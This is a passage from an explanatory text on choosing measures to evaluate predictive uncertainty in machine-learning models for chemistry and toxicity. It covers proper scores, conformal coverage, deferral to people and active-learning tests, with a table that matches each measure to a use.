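The first model needs uncertainties that vary, the second needs one scaling factor, and the third needs better predictions. Separate checks can distinguish these problems. *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity* uses several, including comparing average errors with average uncertainties in successive batches and examining whether uncertainty rises as chemicals become less similar to the training data.

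Using a panel of measures makes selective reporting easier. Suppose a recalibration method has no real effect, and each of five independent measures is equally likely to improve or get worse by chance. At least one will improve 97% of the time. Real measures are correlated, which lowers this probability but doesn't eliminate the risk.

It is best to use a proper score to decide which uncertainties are better overall, and a panel of checks to find out why. The developer should choose the score, checks and bins before seeing the test results, then publish all of them. When the intended use depends on only one property, a direct measure of that property should take priority over the proper score.

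### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | Main measure | Also check | Insufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical error bars | Mean squared z-score, overall and for each level of uncertainty and kind of input | Log score against the best constant, with the same predictions | Miscalibration area, rank correlation |
| Intervals with a guarantee | Coverage, overall and for each kind of input | Interval score | CWC, average width |
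| Deferral to a person, fixed number of cases | Error rate among the answers not referred | AUROC or removal curve | Calibration error |
| Deferral to a person, number not fixed | Total cost of mistakes and referrals | Calibration near the cut-off, Brier score | AUROC |
| Choosing new data | Accuracy after retraining, compared with random choice | Ranking of errors on unfamiliar inputs | ENCE on a random test set |

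Error bars on physical quantities need to be the right size because other scientists will use them in calculations. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* refers to an international standard for expressing such uncertainties, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. When scientists average several results, they often weight each by 1/u², where u is the result's uncertainty. An error bar half the right size then gives a result four times the weight it should have.

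For intervals, a conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage, so the tester still has to check coverage for different kinds of input. A common shortcut is to check that an interval's width is uncorrelated with whether it contains the true value. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* points out that any constant-width interval passes this check, even if it covers too few of the hard cases.

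Deferral has two rows in the table because a ranking is enough only when the number of referrals is fixed in advance.

Ordinary calibration tests are least informative when the uncertainties will be used to choose new data. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* compared uncertainty methods on four measures and found none that did consistently well on all four. Networks that predict their own error variance were well calibrated as measured by the ENCE but did poorly on the two measures that concern unfamiliar molecules. Methods based on the density of the training data did relatively well on both of those measures and at ranking errors. A direct test is to use the uncertainties to choose a batch of molecules, retrain the model on them, and compare its errors with those of a model retrained on a random batch of the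 same size.
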